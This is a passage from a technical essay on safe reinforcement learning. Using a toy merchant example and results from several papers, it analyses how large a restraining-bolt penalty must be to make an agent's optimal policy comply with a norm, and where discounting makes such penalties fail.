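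*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* adds a permission to take wood that starts only after 15 steps. The computed penalty for taking wood was 88.1, and the permission gave a reward of the same size. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from a later one once the permission was active, and then went back to obeying the ban on taking wood.

The penalty and the exception's reward must stay equal. If a designer raises the penalty to 150 but leaves the exception at 100, the merchant loses 50 for a permitted action. If the exception's reward is larger, the merchant gains by using its permission, and if it can do so repeatedly, it has another reason to prolong the run. Overlapping exceptions cause the same problem. If a second permission, also worth 100, allowed taking wood after sundown, a merchant that took its first load at night would receive 100 twice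 and lose 100 once. Joining the two conditions with "or" in a single exception formula would avoid this.

An agent may fail to use even a correctly matched exception if it has trouble recognising when the exception applies. In the Pac-Man experiments, Neufeld and colleagues forbade eating ghosts but permitted eating blue ones. A DQN agent ate about 1.90 blue ghosts a game, roughly as many as an agent without the rule, while the number of forbidden ghosts it ate fell from 1.85 a game to 0.05. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, ate only 0.73 blue ghosts a game, compared with 1.82 without the rule. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO probably had more difficulty using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart.

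The designer also has to foresee each exception and write it down. Tulcan (2026), in *Built to Behave*, regards this as a limitation of normative restraining bolts, since the norms may not cover every case where breaking one is reasonable. His alternative permits a violation whenever the values behind the norm justify it.

### When penalties backfire

Penalties remove the bonus for a long run, but they can create an incentive for a short one when violations would continue until the run ends. For example, a merchant might have a duty to keep a lamp lit until sunrise, with a penalty of 10 for every step on which the lamp is out. If the merchant has run out of oil with 20 steps to go, its discounted penalties total 87.8 at γ = 0.9. If it can end the run immediately at a loss of 50, it will do so unless its remaining trade is worth more than 37.8.

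The test environments in *DERAIL* (2020) isolate this bias and its opposite. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. Staying is best in the version where every step gives a reward of 1, and leaving is best in the version where every step gives a reward of -1. An algorithm that assigns a negative reward to every state will do well in the second version and badly in the first.

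Whether ending an episode early does harm depends on what can end it besides completing the task. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In an environment with several possible endings, agents with negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could take either sign. The agents with negative rewards were penalized on every step, whereas a normative bolt penalizes only violations, so the bias toward ending early should be weaker with a bolt and disappear for an agent that can avoid violations altogether.

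If the task itself requires a violation, the best response to a large penalty may be to do nothing. Suppose the merchant's honest trip, worth 75.37, has to pass through a forbidden area at step 4. With the penalty, the trip is worth 75.37 − 0.656w, which is negative once w exceeds 114.9. A merchant that can stay at home without penalty will then do so. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* reports such a case. When the only rule was to avoid dangerous areas, and the way to the market led through one, the merchant circled near its home until the episode timed out. This looks like procrastination, but the merchant was avoiding a penalty instead of collecting a reward, and it broke no rule. The researchers got it moving by adding a higher-priority rule, a duty to reach the market before sundown.

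An agent may also stop acting because it hasn't yet learned a better policy that is available. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* considers a car that still drives badly and faces a heavy penalty for collisions. The car may correctly learn that its current driving is too dangerous to be worthwhile, then stay parked and never get the practice it needs. The paper suggests starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves.

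## How large must the penalty be when the environment is known?

With a normative bolt, a designer can raise a penalty that may be too small, but how large it must be depends on the environment. If the designer knows the environment completely, including every transition probability and task reward, the threshold weight is a definite number, provided that the largest ratio of task gain to extra violations is finite.

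### Why a finite threshold exists

A deterministic policy picks one action for each state, so an extended MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many such policies. With 100 states and four actions there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Let c again be the policy with the highest task reward among the most compliant policies. Any policy that violates more than c has a finite task gain over c and a positive extra violation count, so the ratio of the two is finite. There are finitely many of these ratios, so the largest is finite and the threshold exists.

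This also holds for policies that choose at random. In a discounted MDP with a fixed start, every randomised policy has the same task value and violation count as some mixture of deterministic policies, and no mixture can have a higher ratio than the highest among the policies in it. For example, a merchant that tosses a coin each morning between the lawful road and the short cut gets half the short cut's gain and half its extra violations, so its ratio is still 27.86.

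Above the threshold, the agent chooses among the most compliant policies. These all incur the same total penalty, so it picks the one with the highest task reward. A large enough weight therefore reproduces strict priority, in which task reward only breaks ties between policies that comply with the rule equally well.

Operations researchers know this result in a more general form. Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, examined when a weighted sum can replace a strict order of objectives. For linear programs, *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) calls the equivalence well known. With three objectives, for instance, the weights M², M and 1 reproduce the strict order if the constant M is large enough. The equivalence applies to the merchant too, because one can write a discounted MDP as a linear program.

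According to the same paper, the weights in earlier versions of the result depend on the right-hand sides of the constraints, which in the linear program for an MDP describe where the agent starts. A penalty of 30 keeps a merchant that starts at home on the lawful road. If the merchant instead starts at the edge of the field, the market is two steps away by the short cut and ten by walking back and around. Crossing then gains 100 × (0.9² − 0.9¹⁰) = 46.1 and incurs the penalty at once, so the threshold is 46.1. A designer who doesn't control the starting point needs the largest threshold over all possible starting points, which is still finite.

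The argument requires a finite list of policies. For example, a merchant might be able to drive its cart at any speed x between 0 and 1, earning an extra task reward of 10x with a probability x² of running someone over. The ratio of gain to violations is 10/x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. With a penalty of w (at least 5), the best speed is 5/w. A penalty of 50 reduces the risk to 1%, and a penalty of 500 reduces it to 0.01%, but no finite penalty makes the merchant stand still. Rounding the speeds to a finite list would restore a threshold, which would be higher for a finer list.

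A designer may know that a threshold exists without knowing its value. Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev (2018) warn that finding weights equivalent to a strict order can take a long time. Several papers on safe reinforcement learning therefore offer formulas for a penalty that is guaranteed to be large enough, using only a few facts about the environment.

### The largest gain over the smallest extra violation

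The threshold is the largest value of a ratio, so dividing the largest gain any policy could make by the smallest extra violation count any policy could have gives an upper bound on it. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem of this kind in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, for rules in linear temporal logic over endless runs. Their automaton accepts a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. The agent gets a reward of 1 at each visit, discounted by a fixed factor from one visit to the next, however many steps lie between them.

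Write S(π) for the expected total of these rewards. The agent maximises V(π) + λS(π), where the multiplier λ plays the part of the weight. The theorem assumes a gap: every policy that misses the highest possible S misses it by more than some ε > 0. Then for any

λ > λ* = (r_max − r_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

the optimal policy has the highest possible S and earns the most task reward among policies that do. The proof compares a policy that has the highest S with a less compliant rival. The rival's lead in task reward is at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), the worst-case gain from a lasting advantage, and it falls behind by more than λε in the rule's reward. If λ exceeds λ*, the loss outweighs the lead.

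The guarantee covers S, which is only a proxy for the probability of satisfying the formula. Shah and colleagues rely on an earlier result that a policy with the highest S has close to the highest probability of satisfying the formula if the designer picks the factor between visits well.

For a normative bolt, the same proof works with −N in place of S, and ε becomes the smallest extra violation count. In the short-cut example, ε is 0.81. With task rewards between 0 and 100 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 100/(0.81 × 0.1), or about 1,235. The true threshold is 27.86, about 44 times smaller.

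Shah and colleagues observe that the gap assumption always holds for a finite set of policies, but their problem allows policies that choose at random. A merchant that takes the short cut one time in a million complies almost fully, and taking it less often makes the shortfall smaller still. Over all randomised policies there is therefore no gap, and the theorem doesn't apply. Its conclusion still holds in a finite MDP with a normative bolt. The merchant that cheats one time in a million also makes only a millionth of the gain, and by the argument about mixtures, a weight sufficient for the deterministic policies is sufficient for all. The cart is different because its risk shrinks faster than its gain.

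The other formulas replace ε, which a designer seldom knows, with something easier to find out.

### A violation a known number of steps away

In a deterministic environment, a designer may know how many steps can pass between the action that makes a violation inevitable and the violation itself. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give a formula for the penalty in this case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Like Massiani and colleagues, they assume that this number has a maximum, H.

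Thomas and colleagues use a different kind of penalty from a normative bolt's. After a violation the agent stays in the unsafe state forever and receives −C on every step in place of its task reward. Their lemma states that every optimal policy avoids unsafe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

An agent that makes the fatal move earns at most r_max on each of the H steps before the violation and −C on every step afterwards. One that stays safe can count on at least r_min on every step. Safety is better when

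(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ)/(1 − γ) < r_min/(1 − γ),

and solving for C gives the bound.

The endless series of penalties has the same value as a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of the violation, and Thomas and colleagues' program applies it in that form. For task rewards between 0 and 1, the single penalty has to exceed about 10.6 at γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the values they used in their experiments. The threshold rises to 173 at γ = 0.99 and H = 100, and to about 376,000 at γ = 0.9 and H = 100.

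The lemma has a small error. Thomas and colleagues count H from the first state in which the violation is inevitable, one step after the action that leads there, so their proof leaves out one reward. Suppose an agent can stay put and earn nothing, or enter a doomed state, earning 1 on the way in and 1 more on the way to the violation. Their H is 1, so at γ = 0.9 the lemma requires a C above 0.11, but the doomed route is better than staying put for any C below 0.23. Counting H from the action, as here, corrects the formula. The difference is slight at γ = 0.99, where an H of 10 by their count requires a lump sum of 11.7 instead of 10.6.

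A bolt that applies one penalty and lets the run continue needs more, because the violator keeps earning. The smallest extra violation count is then γᴴ, and the general formula gives

w > (r_max − r_min) / (γᴴ(1 − γ)).

In the three cases above, this comes to about 111, 273 and 376,000. Ending the run lowers the required penalty by exactly r_max/(1 − γ), the most a violator could earn afterwards. This reduction is 100 at γ = 0.99 and only 10 at γ = 0.9, too small to change the rounded figure of 376,000.

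Applying the penalty earlier reduces its required size much more. In Zhang and Guo (2022), *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, a classifier estimates at every step how likely the current action is to lead to a violation, and λ times that estimate is subtracted from the agent's reward. Suppose a doomed run lasts 100 steps, the estimated risk rises steadily from 0 to 1, and the designer treats any estimate above one half as unsafe. At γ = 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1, their lower bound for λ is about 390. Thomas and colleagues' C, also a per-step penalty, has to exceed 37,600 for the same H. Most of the difference comes from halving the delay. But Zhang and Guo's proof compares a penalised unsafe run with an unpenalised safe one, so it assumes that the classifier raises no false alarms on safe runs. The steady rise in risk is also an assumption.

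These results all concern an agent that maximises its expected reward exactly. Thomas and colleagues' learning algorithm builds on soft actor-critic, which also rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, so even a very bad action keeps some small probability. For such agents, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves the weaker result that for every tolerance δ above zero, there is a finite penalty beyond which the optimal policy is δ-safe, meaning that its discounted risk stays within δ. A stricter tolerance may require a larger penalty, and the theorem does not give a penalty for δ = 0.

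### When violations depend on chance

The penalty has to be larger when an act breaks the rule only some of the time, as with the short cut. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) give a penalty for this case that doesn't require an estimate of H. They assume that the number of states, n, is finite, that task rewards are never negative, and that a fixed penalty replaces the task reward in every unsafe state.

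Without chance, their penalty is

r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy starts repeating itself once it has visited every state it will ever reach, so if it hasn't broken the rule within n steps, it never will. Any policy that breaks the rule therefore does so early enough for the penalty to outweigh r_max/(1 − γ), the most task reward it could ever collect. Its total is then negative, while a policy that never breaks the rule has a total of at least zero.

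The sign of the best total therefore also shows whether the rule is feasible. If the total is zero or more, the optimal policy never breaks the rule and earns at least as much as any other policy that never breaks it. If the total is negative, every policy breaks the rule at some point, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee that the agent breaks it as little as possible. An example is a merchant who can't stay at home and whose only road to the market runs through a forbidden area.

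With chance, Miller and colleagues divide by p, the least probability of any path of length n:

r_max / (pγⁿ(1 − γ)).

If b is the smallest non-zero probability of any single transition, then p is at least bⁿ, so a designer who knows only b and n can use bⁿ instead of p. The proof is nearly the same. A policy that can violate does so within n steps with probability at least p, so dividing the penalty by p restores its expected size.

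The exponent n makes these numbers enormous. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and 100 states, the penalty is about 376,000 if every transition is deterministic. If some transitions have two equally likely outcomes, so that b = 0.5, it is about 5 × 10³⁵.

For a restraining bolt, n counts the states of the extended MDP. A rule with a two-state automaton doubles 100 environment states to 200, which raises the penalty from 376,000 to about 14 billion even in a deterministic environment. Adding a third automaton state, perhaps to record whether the merchant has already been to the market, would multiply the penalty again by about 38,000. The penalty grows this much even though the agent might gain the same task reward from breaking the rule in all three cases.

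### Without discounting

The factors γᴴ and γⁿ come from discounting, so removing it might give a better formula. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) set γ = 1 and consider tasks in which the agent must eventually reach one of several end states, some unsafe. A violation ends the run, so it can happen only once, and the violation count is the probability of finishing in an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it makes that probability as low as possible from every state, so a policy can be safe even when some violations are unavoidable.

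Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to an end state, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability C (unrelated to Thomas and colleagues' penalty) measures how far the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of different policies has a state where their probabilities of finishing safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then lie below the "Minmax penalty"

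(R_min − R_max) · D/C,

or below R_min, if that is lower.

This is the general bound again. Any two policies differ in task reward by at most (R_max − R_min)D, and an unsafe policy raises the probability of a violation by at least C in at least one state.

Taken literally, the definition of C can leave the formula undefined. If two equally safe roads lead to the market, a merchant can follow two different policies with the same probability of violation, so C is 0. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this in their example by counting only the "relevant" policies. The minimum should be taken only over pairs of policies that differ in safety.

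Their example is a chain of four states. The agent starts in s₀, s₁ is unsafe and s₃ is the goal. Action a₁ leads from s₀ to s₂ with probability 1 − p and to s₁ with probability p, and a₂ swaps these probabilities. From s₂, every action leads to s₃ with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent in s₂. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into s₁, which carries the penalty. Action a₁ is the safe choice for any p below one half.

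At p = 0 the safe route loses 2 units of reward, so the penalty must exceed 2. The formula gives the same figure, since D = 2 and C = 1. As p grows, D stays at 2 and C falls to 1 − 2p, so the formula gives 2/(1 − 2p). The chain's own threshold is easier to find because the agent chooses only whether s₁ or s₂ is the more likely next state. Going through s₂ loses 1 + 1/(1 − p) units of reward on average, so the agent prefers s₂ whenever going through s₁ loses more than that.

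| p | Threshold for the chain's own task | Threshold for the worst task reward in the same range | Minmax formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 2.96 | 27.5 | 100 |

The second half of the 2023 paper's main theorem makes a stronger claim, that any penalty smaller than the formula's makes the optimal policy unsafe "for all R", meaning for every task reward. The chain in the table is a counterexample, because at p = 0.25 the formula gives a penalty of 4, but the optimal policy is safe with a penalty of 3.

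The claim fails even on the more charitable reading that a smaller penalty is unsafe for at least one task reward in the permitted range. In the chain, the task that most favours unsafe behaviour gives a reward of −1 for trying a₁, 0 for taking a₂ when it leads to s₂, and −1 for every step spent in s₂. At p = 0.25 this task needs a penalty of 2.83, so a penalty of 3 is safe for every task with step rewards between −1 and 0. The formula is exact only if a single pair of policies has both the largest possible gain and the smallest possible difference in safety, and the chain has such a pair only when p = 0.

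The researchers have since changed the claim. In a poster also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that leads to safe optimal policies regardless of the task reward. They now use D and C to give only an upper and a lower bound on it, and they add that finding it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does so efficiently in all environments. In a further version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) have the agent estimate a penalty from its own value estimates while it learns, and they do not claim an exact bound in the abstract.

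A designer would rely on the 2023 theorem for its guarantee that a penalty larger than the formula's is large enough. That half of the theorem doesn't depend on the refuted half, but it covers only tasks that are sure to end and in which a violation ends the run. It doesn't cover a merchant that can break a rule, carry on trading and break it again.

### Why the formulas exceed the threshold

For task rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted formulas compare as follows.

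| What the designer knows | Penalty at γ = 0.99 | Penalty at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No chance, H = 10, the run stops at a violation | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| No chance, H = 10, the run continues | 111 | 28.7 |
| No chance, 100 states | 273 | 376,000 |
| 100 states, smallest transition probability 0.5 | 3 × 10³² | 5 × 10³⁵ |

When a designer knows less about how violations come about, the formula has to allow for rarer and more distant ones. Knowing H helps a great deal when the agent is short-sighted, because without it the designer has to assume that a violation could take as many steps as there are states.

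If the map in the forbidden field example has 12 squares and the automaton has two states, then n = 24. With rewards of up to 100 and γ = 0.9, Miller and colleagues' formula gives about 12,500, or 450 times the threshold of 27.86. In the variant where crossing breaks the rule only one time in ten, the threshold is 278.6. The formula that divides by bⁿ gives 10²⁴ times its previous value, about 10²⁸, as if the merchant had to suffer 24 unlikely accidents in a row before breaking the rule. Here a single accident breaks the rule, so dividing by 0.1 would have been enough.

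The other reason the penalties are larger than necessary is that every discounted formula here allows for the largest task gain that the range of rewards permits. With rewards between 0 and 100 and γ = 0.9, that is up to 1,000, but the merchant gains only 22.56. This alone explains why the general formula gave 1,235 for the short cut, since its violation count was exact.

In the chain at p = 0.49, the formula fails because it combines two extremes. The two actions differ very little in safety, which makes C tiny, but for the same reason they also differ very little in expected cost. So the true ratio barely changes, while the formula's ratio reaches 100.

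A better proof would not lower all of these numbers. In an environment where the agent can either stay put and receive r_min forever or enter a corridor that gives r_max per step for H steps and then ends in a violation, the threshold for C is exactly the one in Thomas and colleagues' formula, with H counted from the action. Any formula that uses only r_min, r_max, γ and H must also hold in this environment, so it cannot give a lower threshold.

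The designer can justify a smaller penalty only by using more knowledge of the environment. The most obvious improvement is to replace the imagined gain with the real one. Standard planning methods can compute the highest task value with no rule in force (65.61 for the merchant) and the highest task value among the most compliant policies (43.05). Dividing the difference by the smallest extra violation count gives 27.86, the true threshold in this example. But by then the designer has already worked out the lawful policy that the bolt was supposed to teach.

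## Can any finite penalty stand in for a hard constraint?

A hard constraint is a rule that the agent must keep with probability 1, or with the highest achievable probability if that is impossible, regardless of the task reward. For any single known environment with finitely many policies, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy as compliant as possible, at least when compliance is measured by the discounted violation count. A designer who doesn't know the environment would need one penalty that does this in every environment, and no such penalty exists. A penalty fixed in advance can bring the agent close to full compliance in every environment, but this guarantee is much weaker for late violations than for early ones.

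Even in a known environment, the penalty has to grow in proportion to the violation count. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties, such as quadratic ones, typically match the constraint exactly only with an infinite coefficient. Suppose the merchant takes the forbidden short cut with probability q, gaining 22.56q at a violation count of 0.81q. If the penalty is proportional to the count, any weight w above 27.86 makes q = 0 the best choice. If the designer penalises the square of the count instead, the penalty shrinks faster than the gain as q approaches 0. Even at w = 1,000, the merchant does best by taking the short cut 1.7% of the time.

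### Work or idle

Suppose that on each step the merchant can drive its cart to work or stay idle. Work pays 1 but carries a probability ε of running someone over, which breaks the rule, incurs the penalty w and ends the run. Idling pays 0 and is perfectly safe. A step of work brings 1 and an expected penalty of εw, and if nothing goes wrong the merchant faces the same choice again. Always working is therefore worth

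V = (1 − εw) / (1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The denominator is positive, so working beats idling whenever ε is below 1/w. The discount factor changes the size of V but not its sign, so patient and impatient merchants make the same choice.

If each step of work has a probability ε > 0 of running someone over, a merchant that always works will eventually do so with probability 1, and an idle one never will. The hard constraint therefore requires idleness, however small ε is. With a penalty of w = 10,000 and ε = 0.00005, each step of work is still worth 0.5 after the expected penalty, so the merchant works, and half of all runs end in a violation within about 13,900 steps.

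The threshold weight here is 1/ε, or 20,000. If the risk were ten times smaller, the threshold would be 200,000. Each version of the environment has a finite threshold, but the thresholds have no upper limit, so any penalty the designer picks is too small for some version. Knowing the smallest non-zero probability in the environment would rule out the worst cases, which is why Miller and colleagues' formula takes it as an input.

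### How close a fixed penalty comes

Let π be an optimal policy for the summed reward and c the best-paid of the most compliant policies. Because π is optimal,

V(π) − w·N(π) ≥ V(c) − w·N(c).

Rearranging this, and using the largest task gain that the range of rewards permits, gives

N(π) − N(c) ≤ (r_max − r_min) / ((1 − γ)w).

This bound holds in every environment, including those with infinitely many policies. If a run can end early, the range of rewards must include 0, because the agent earns 0 after the run ends. Doubling the penalty halves the bound, so a designer can shrink the excess violation count as far as they like without knowing any transition probabilities.

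In the work-or-idle example with γ = 0.99 and w = 10,000, the bound on the discounted count is 0.01 and the working merchant's actual count is about 0.005, yet this merchant is certain to run someone over. The count is so small because the accident typically happens thousands of steps into the run, where it adds practically nothing.

The count N does limit the probability of an early violation. Any violation by step T adds at least γᵀ to N, so the probability of one by then is at most N/γᵀ. Suppose some policy c never breaks the rule, so N(c) = 0, and task rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 and w = 10,000, N is at most 0.01. Since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.366, the chance of a violation within 100 steps is at most about 2.7%. The bound exceeds 100% from step 459 onwards, so it doesn't limit the chance of a violation within 1,000 steps.

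Even a better proof would not extend the guarantee much further. Suppose a bargain pays the merchant 1 on every step forever but commits it to one certain violation at step 460. Discounted to the start, the payments are worth 100 and the penalty of 10,000 only 98.2, so the merchant does better to accept than to stay idle.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar conversion for agents that must keep a discounted cost within a limit. If the designer sets that limit to keep the risk over T steps within δ, the true risk can exceed δ because of discounting, by an amount of order δT(1 − γ), which vanishes as γ approaches 1. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) has a similar lemma, which applies only when γ is close enough to 1 and the horizon is short enough.

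Turned around, the bound gives a penalty that keeps the risk of a violation within T steps below δ:

w = (r_max − r_min) / (δ(1 − γ)γᵀ).

For a 1% risk over 1,000 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, this comes to:

| γ | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 0.99 | 230 million |
| 0.999 | 272,000 |
| 0.9999 | 1.1 million |

The required penalty is large when γ is low, because a violation near step 1,000 hardly counts, and when γ is very high, because the possible task gains add up to more. The formula's smallest penalty is at γ = T/(T + 1), where w is about 2.7 × T(r_max − r_min)/δ. A designer who can specify a horizon and an acceptable risk can therefore get a guarantee with a finite penalty, again provided that some policy never breaks the rule. The required penalty rises without limit as the horizon grows.

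### When even an infinite penalty errs

In the limit as w grows, the agent gives strict priority to minimizing the discounted violation count. This is enough to satisfy a hard constraint if some policy never breaks the rule. Every possible violation adds to the count, so a count of zero means that the agent never breaks the rule, with probability 1.

*SB-TRPO* (2025), a method for training agents under hard constraints, relies on this fact. It sets the limit on expected discounted cost to zero, because any positive limit permits some violations. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a matching result for agents that try to reach a safe region. Discounting preserves whether there is any chance of arriving safely, but not the size of that chance. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies penalties when training language models, proves that as the penalty tends to infinity,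 the optimal policy satisfies the constraint with probability 1. The proof assumes that the limiting problem has an optimal policy of finite value. This holds if some policy satisfies the constraint and has a finite expected return.

When no policy can avoid all violations, the discounted count and the probability of a violation may rank policies differently. Suppose the merchant must choose between two routes at γ = 0.9. The first leads to a certain violation at step 50, which counts 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The second carries a 1% chance of a violation now and none later, which counts 0.01. The merchant takes the first route and is certain to break the rule, though the second route gave it a 99% chance of keeping it. Raising w doesn't help, because w multiplies both counts. An infinite penalty would give the merchant no reason to prefer either route, since both would be worth minus infinity.

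Raising γ above about 0.912 makes the certain violation outweigh the 1% chance, so the merchant chooses correctly. If the certain violation comes at step 500 instead, γ must exceed 0.991.

### No discounted reward is right in every environment

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no choice of γ or of rewards avoids this problem. They consider reward machines, automata that track the run and can give any reward on any transition. A restraining bolt is a special case. The designer knows the states, the actions and the rule, but not the transition probabilities. The theorem describes a set of states and actions for which every choice of reward machine and discount factor fails under some transition probabilities. Some policy with the highest discounted reward then doesn't have the highest probability of satisfying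 the rule. This setting has no task reward, so the failure can't come from how the constraint reward is weighted against it. The result holds even for rewards that depend on the whole history of the run.

Alur and colleagues prove this for a rule that the agent must eventually reach a goal, and they say the proof adapts easily to safety rules. A safety version needs only a merchant choosing between two roads. The high road breaks the rule at once with probability 1% and is safe afterward. The low road breaks it with probability η on every step. If η is 0, the low road is safe, so the rewards must make it strictly better than the high road. Discounted value changes continuously with η, so the low road still has the higher value when η is slightly above 0. But a merchant on the low road will then eventually break the rule with probability 1, compared with 1% on the high road. With a single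 penalty for the violation and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the merchant takes the low road whenever η is below about 0.0001.

Alur and colleagues also show that no translation of safety rules into discounted reward can guarantee that a policy with nearly optimal reward is nearly optimal at keeping the rules. This matters because learning algorithms usually find nearly optimal policies at best. The result holds even if the translation can alter the decision problem as well as the rewards, as long as each step of the altered problem takes at most one step in the real environment.

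The work-or-idle merchant shows how badly a nearly optimal policy can behave. Let ε be 0.00005, γ 0.99 and the penalty 1,000,000, which is 50 times the threshold. Idling forever is optimal and has a discounted value of 0, while working from the start has a value of −4,876. A merchant that idles for 2,000 steps and then works forever has a value of −0.000009, but it will eventually run someone over with probability 1. If the penalty were a hundred times larger, the merchant would only have to idle for about 460 more steps to come equally close to the optimum.

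Alur and colleagues also show that the difficulty lies partly in safety rules themselves, whatever rewards the designer uses. Suppose the merchant can work in two places, one safe and the other with an accident risk of 0.00005 per step. The merchant has a 95% chance of seeing no accident in 1,000 steps at the dangerous place, in which case it can't tell the two apart. If the risk were smaller, it would need a longer trial. So no algorithm can guarantee that it will probably find a near-optimal policy after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with such guarantees, called PAC (probably approximately correct), do exist for discounted reward.

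That is a reason to accept discounting. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) builds it into the logic. The formula "always p" has a value of 1 if p never fails and 1 − λⁿ if it first fails at step n, where λ is a discount factor. At λ = 0.99, a run that keeps the rule for 500 steps and then breaks it scores 0.993. With this change, small differences in the transition probabilities no longer cause jumps in a policy's value, and PAC algorithms become possible.

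When every operator in the formula has the same discount factor, a reward machine can reproduce these scores exactly. For a rule of the form "never do this", a normative bolt with a single penalty reproduces them up to a constant factor, because a violation at step n lowers the agent's return by wγⁿ. The bolt therefore exactly expresses a weaker rule, that the agent should delay the violation as long as possible.

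### Raising the discount factor

If late violations count for too little, moving γ closer to 1 gives them more weight. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that observe only part of their surroundings. The agent receives −1 if it enters a bad state and 0 otherwise. For any given policy, as γ tends to 1, the expected discounted reward plus 1 approaches the probability of staying safe forever.

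One half of the proposition they draw from this is too strong, because it fixes γ before the policy is chosen. Whatever γ is, a policy that waits long enough before entering a bad state has an expected reward close to 0 and a zero probability of staying safe. The error doesn't invalidate their results, because a model checker computes the true probability for every controller before their program returns it. This check is useful because their planner ran at γ = 0.95, which gives a violation at step 50 a weight of only 0.077.

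If the bolt's single penalty is the only reward in a finite environment, a single γ below 1 is enough to ensure that optimal policies have the lowest possible probability of ever breaking the rule. Any γ above the Blackwell discount factor is sufficient. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines this factor as a value above which every discounted-optimal policy remains optimal as γ rises towards 1.

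This γ can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound based on the number of states, the size of the rewards (as whole numbers) and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. For five states, rewards between −1 and 1 and probabilities in tenths, any γ above 0.99999875 is enough by this bound. The paper also constructs an environment of this size that needs a γ of about 0.9999.

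Their construction closely resembles work-or-idle once its costs are read as rewards. Idling earns a reward of 0. Working earns 1, but four mishaps in a row, each with probability 1/10, lead to a state where the agent receives −1 on every step forever. Working is the better choice at any γ below about 0.9999, and each mishap added to the chain moves this threshold ten times closer to 1.

Raising γ works there because the loss never stops. Its total, 1/(1 − γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and eventually outweighs any small probability. A single penalty of w doesn't grow with γ. In the original work-or-idle example, the merchant's choice depends only on εw, so no γ below 1 changes it. Where a violation brings a lasting advantage, as with the stolen cart, raising γ makes the violation more attractive. The bound on the excess violation count guarantees greater compliance as γ rises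 only if w grows faster than 1/(1 − γ).

Choosing a suitable γ is also difficult in practice. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) point out that most algorithms for discounted reward become unstable as γ approaches 1, and that the γ a designer needs depends on the environment's unknown dynamics. According to *ProSh* (2025), implementers often give costs a higher discount factor than rewards. They can't do this with a restraining bolt, because it adds both into one reward.

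### Averaging instead of discounting

Another fix is to drop discounting and have the agent maximise its average reward per step over an endless run. Alur and colleagues (2021) prove that this gives an exact translation for rules about reaching a goal or staying safe. For a safety rule, the agent receives 1 on every step until it breaks the rule and 0 from then on. A run averages 1 if it never breaks the rule and 0 if it does, however late the violation comes, so the expected average equals the probability of keeping the rule. The original restraining bolt used this same compliance reward, which encouraged stalling under discounting.

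Rules that require something to happen repeatedly are harder. Alur and colleagues showed that no average-reward machine that reads only the facts in the rule can handle "b must be true infinitely often" in all environments. They left open whether a machine fitted to the environment's states and actions could. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proved that one can, for every rule in linear temporal logic and without knowledge of the transition probabilities, but the machine needs some finite memory.

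These theorems cover the rule on its own, and the weight matters again once a task reward is added. A single penalty averages out to zero over an endless run, so the bolt would have to subtract w on every step after a violation. In the work-or-idle example, any positive w then makes idling the better choice, because a merchant that always works ends up losing w per step, while an idle one averages 0. But suppose a single trip, with probability ε of an accident, opens up a trade that yields 1 per step forever, whether or not the accident happens. The trip has an expected average reward of 1 − εw, so the merchant goes whenever w is below 1/ε. This is the same threshold as before, and it still has no upper limit across environments.

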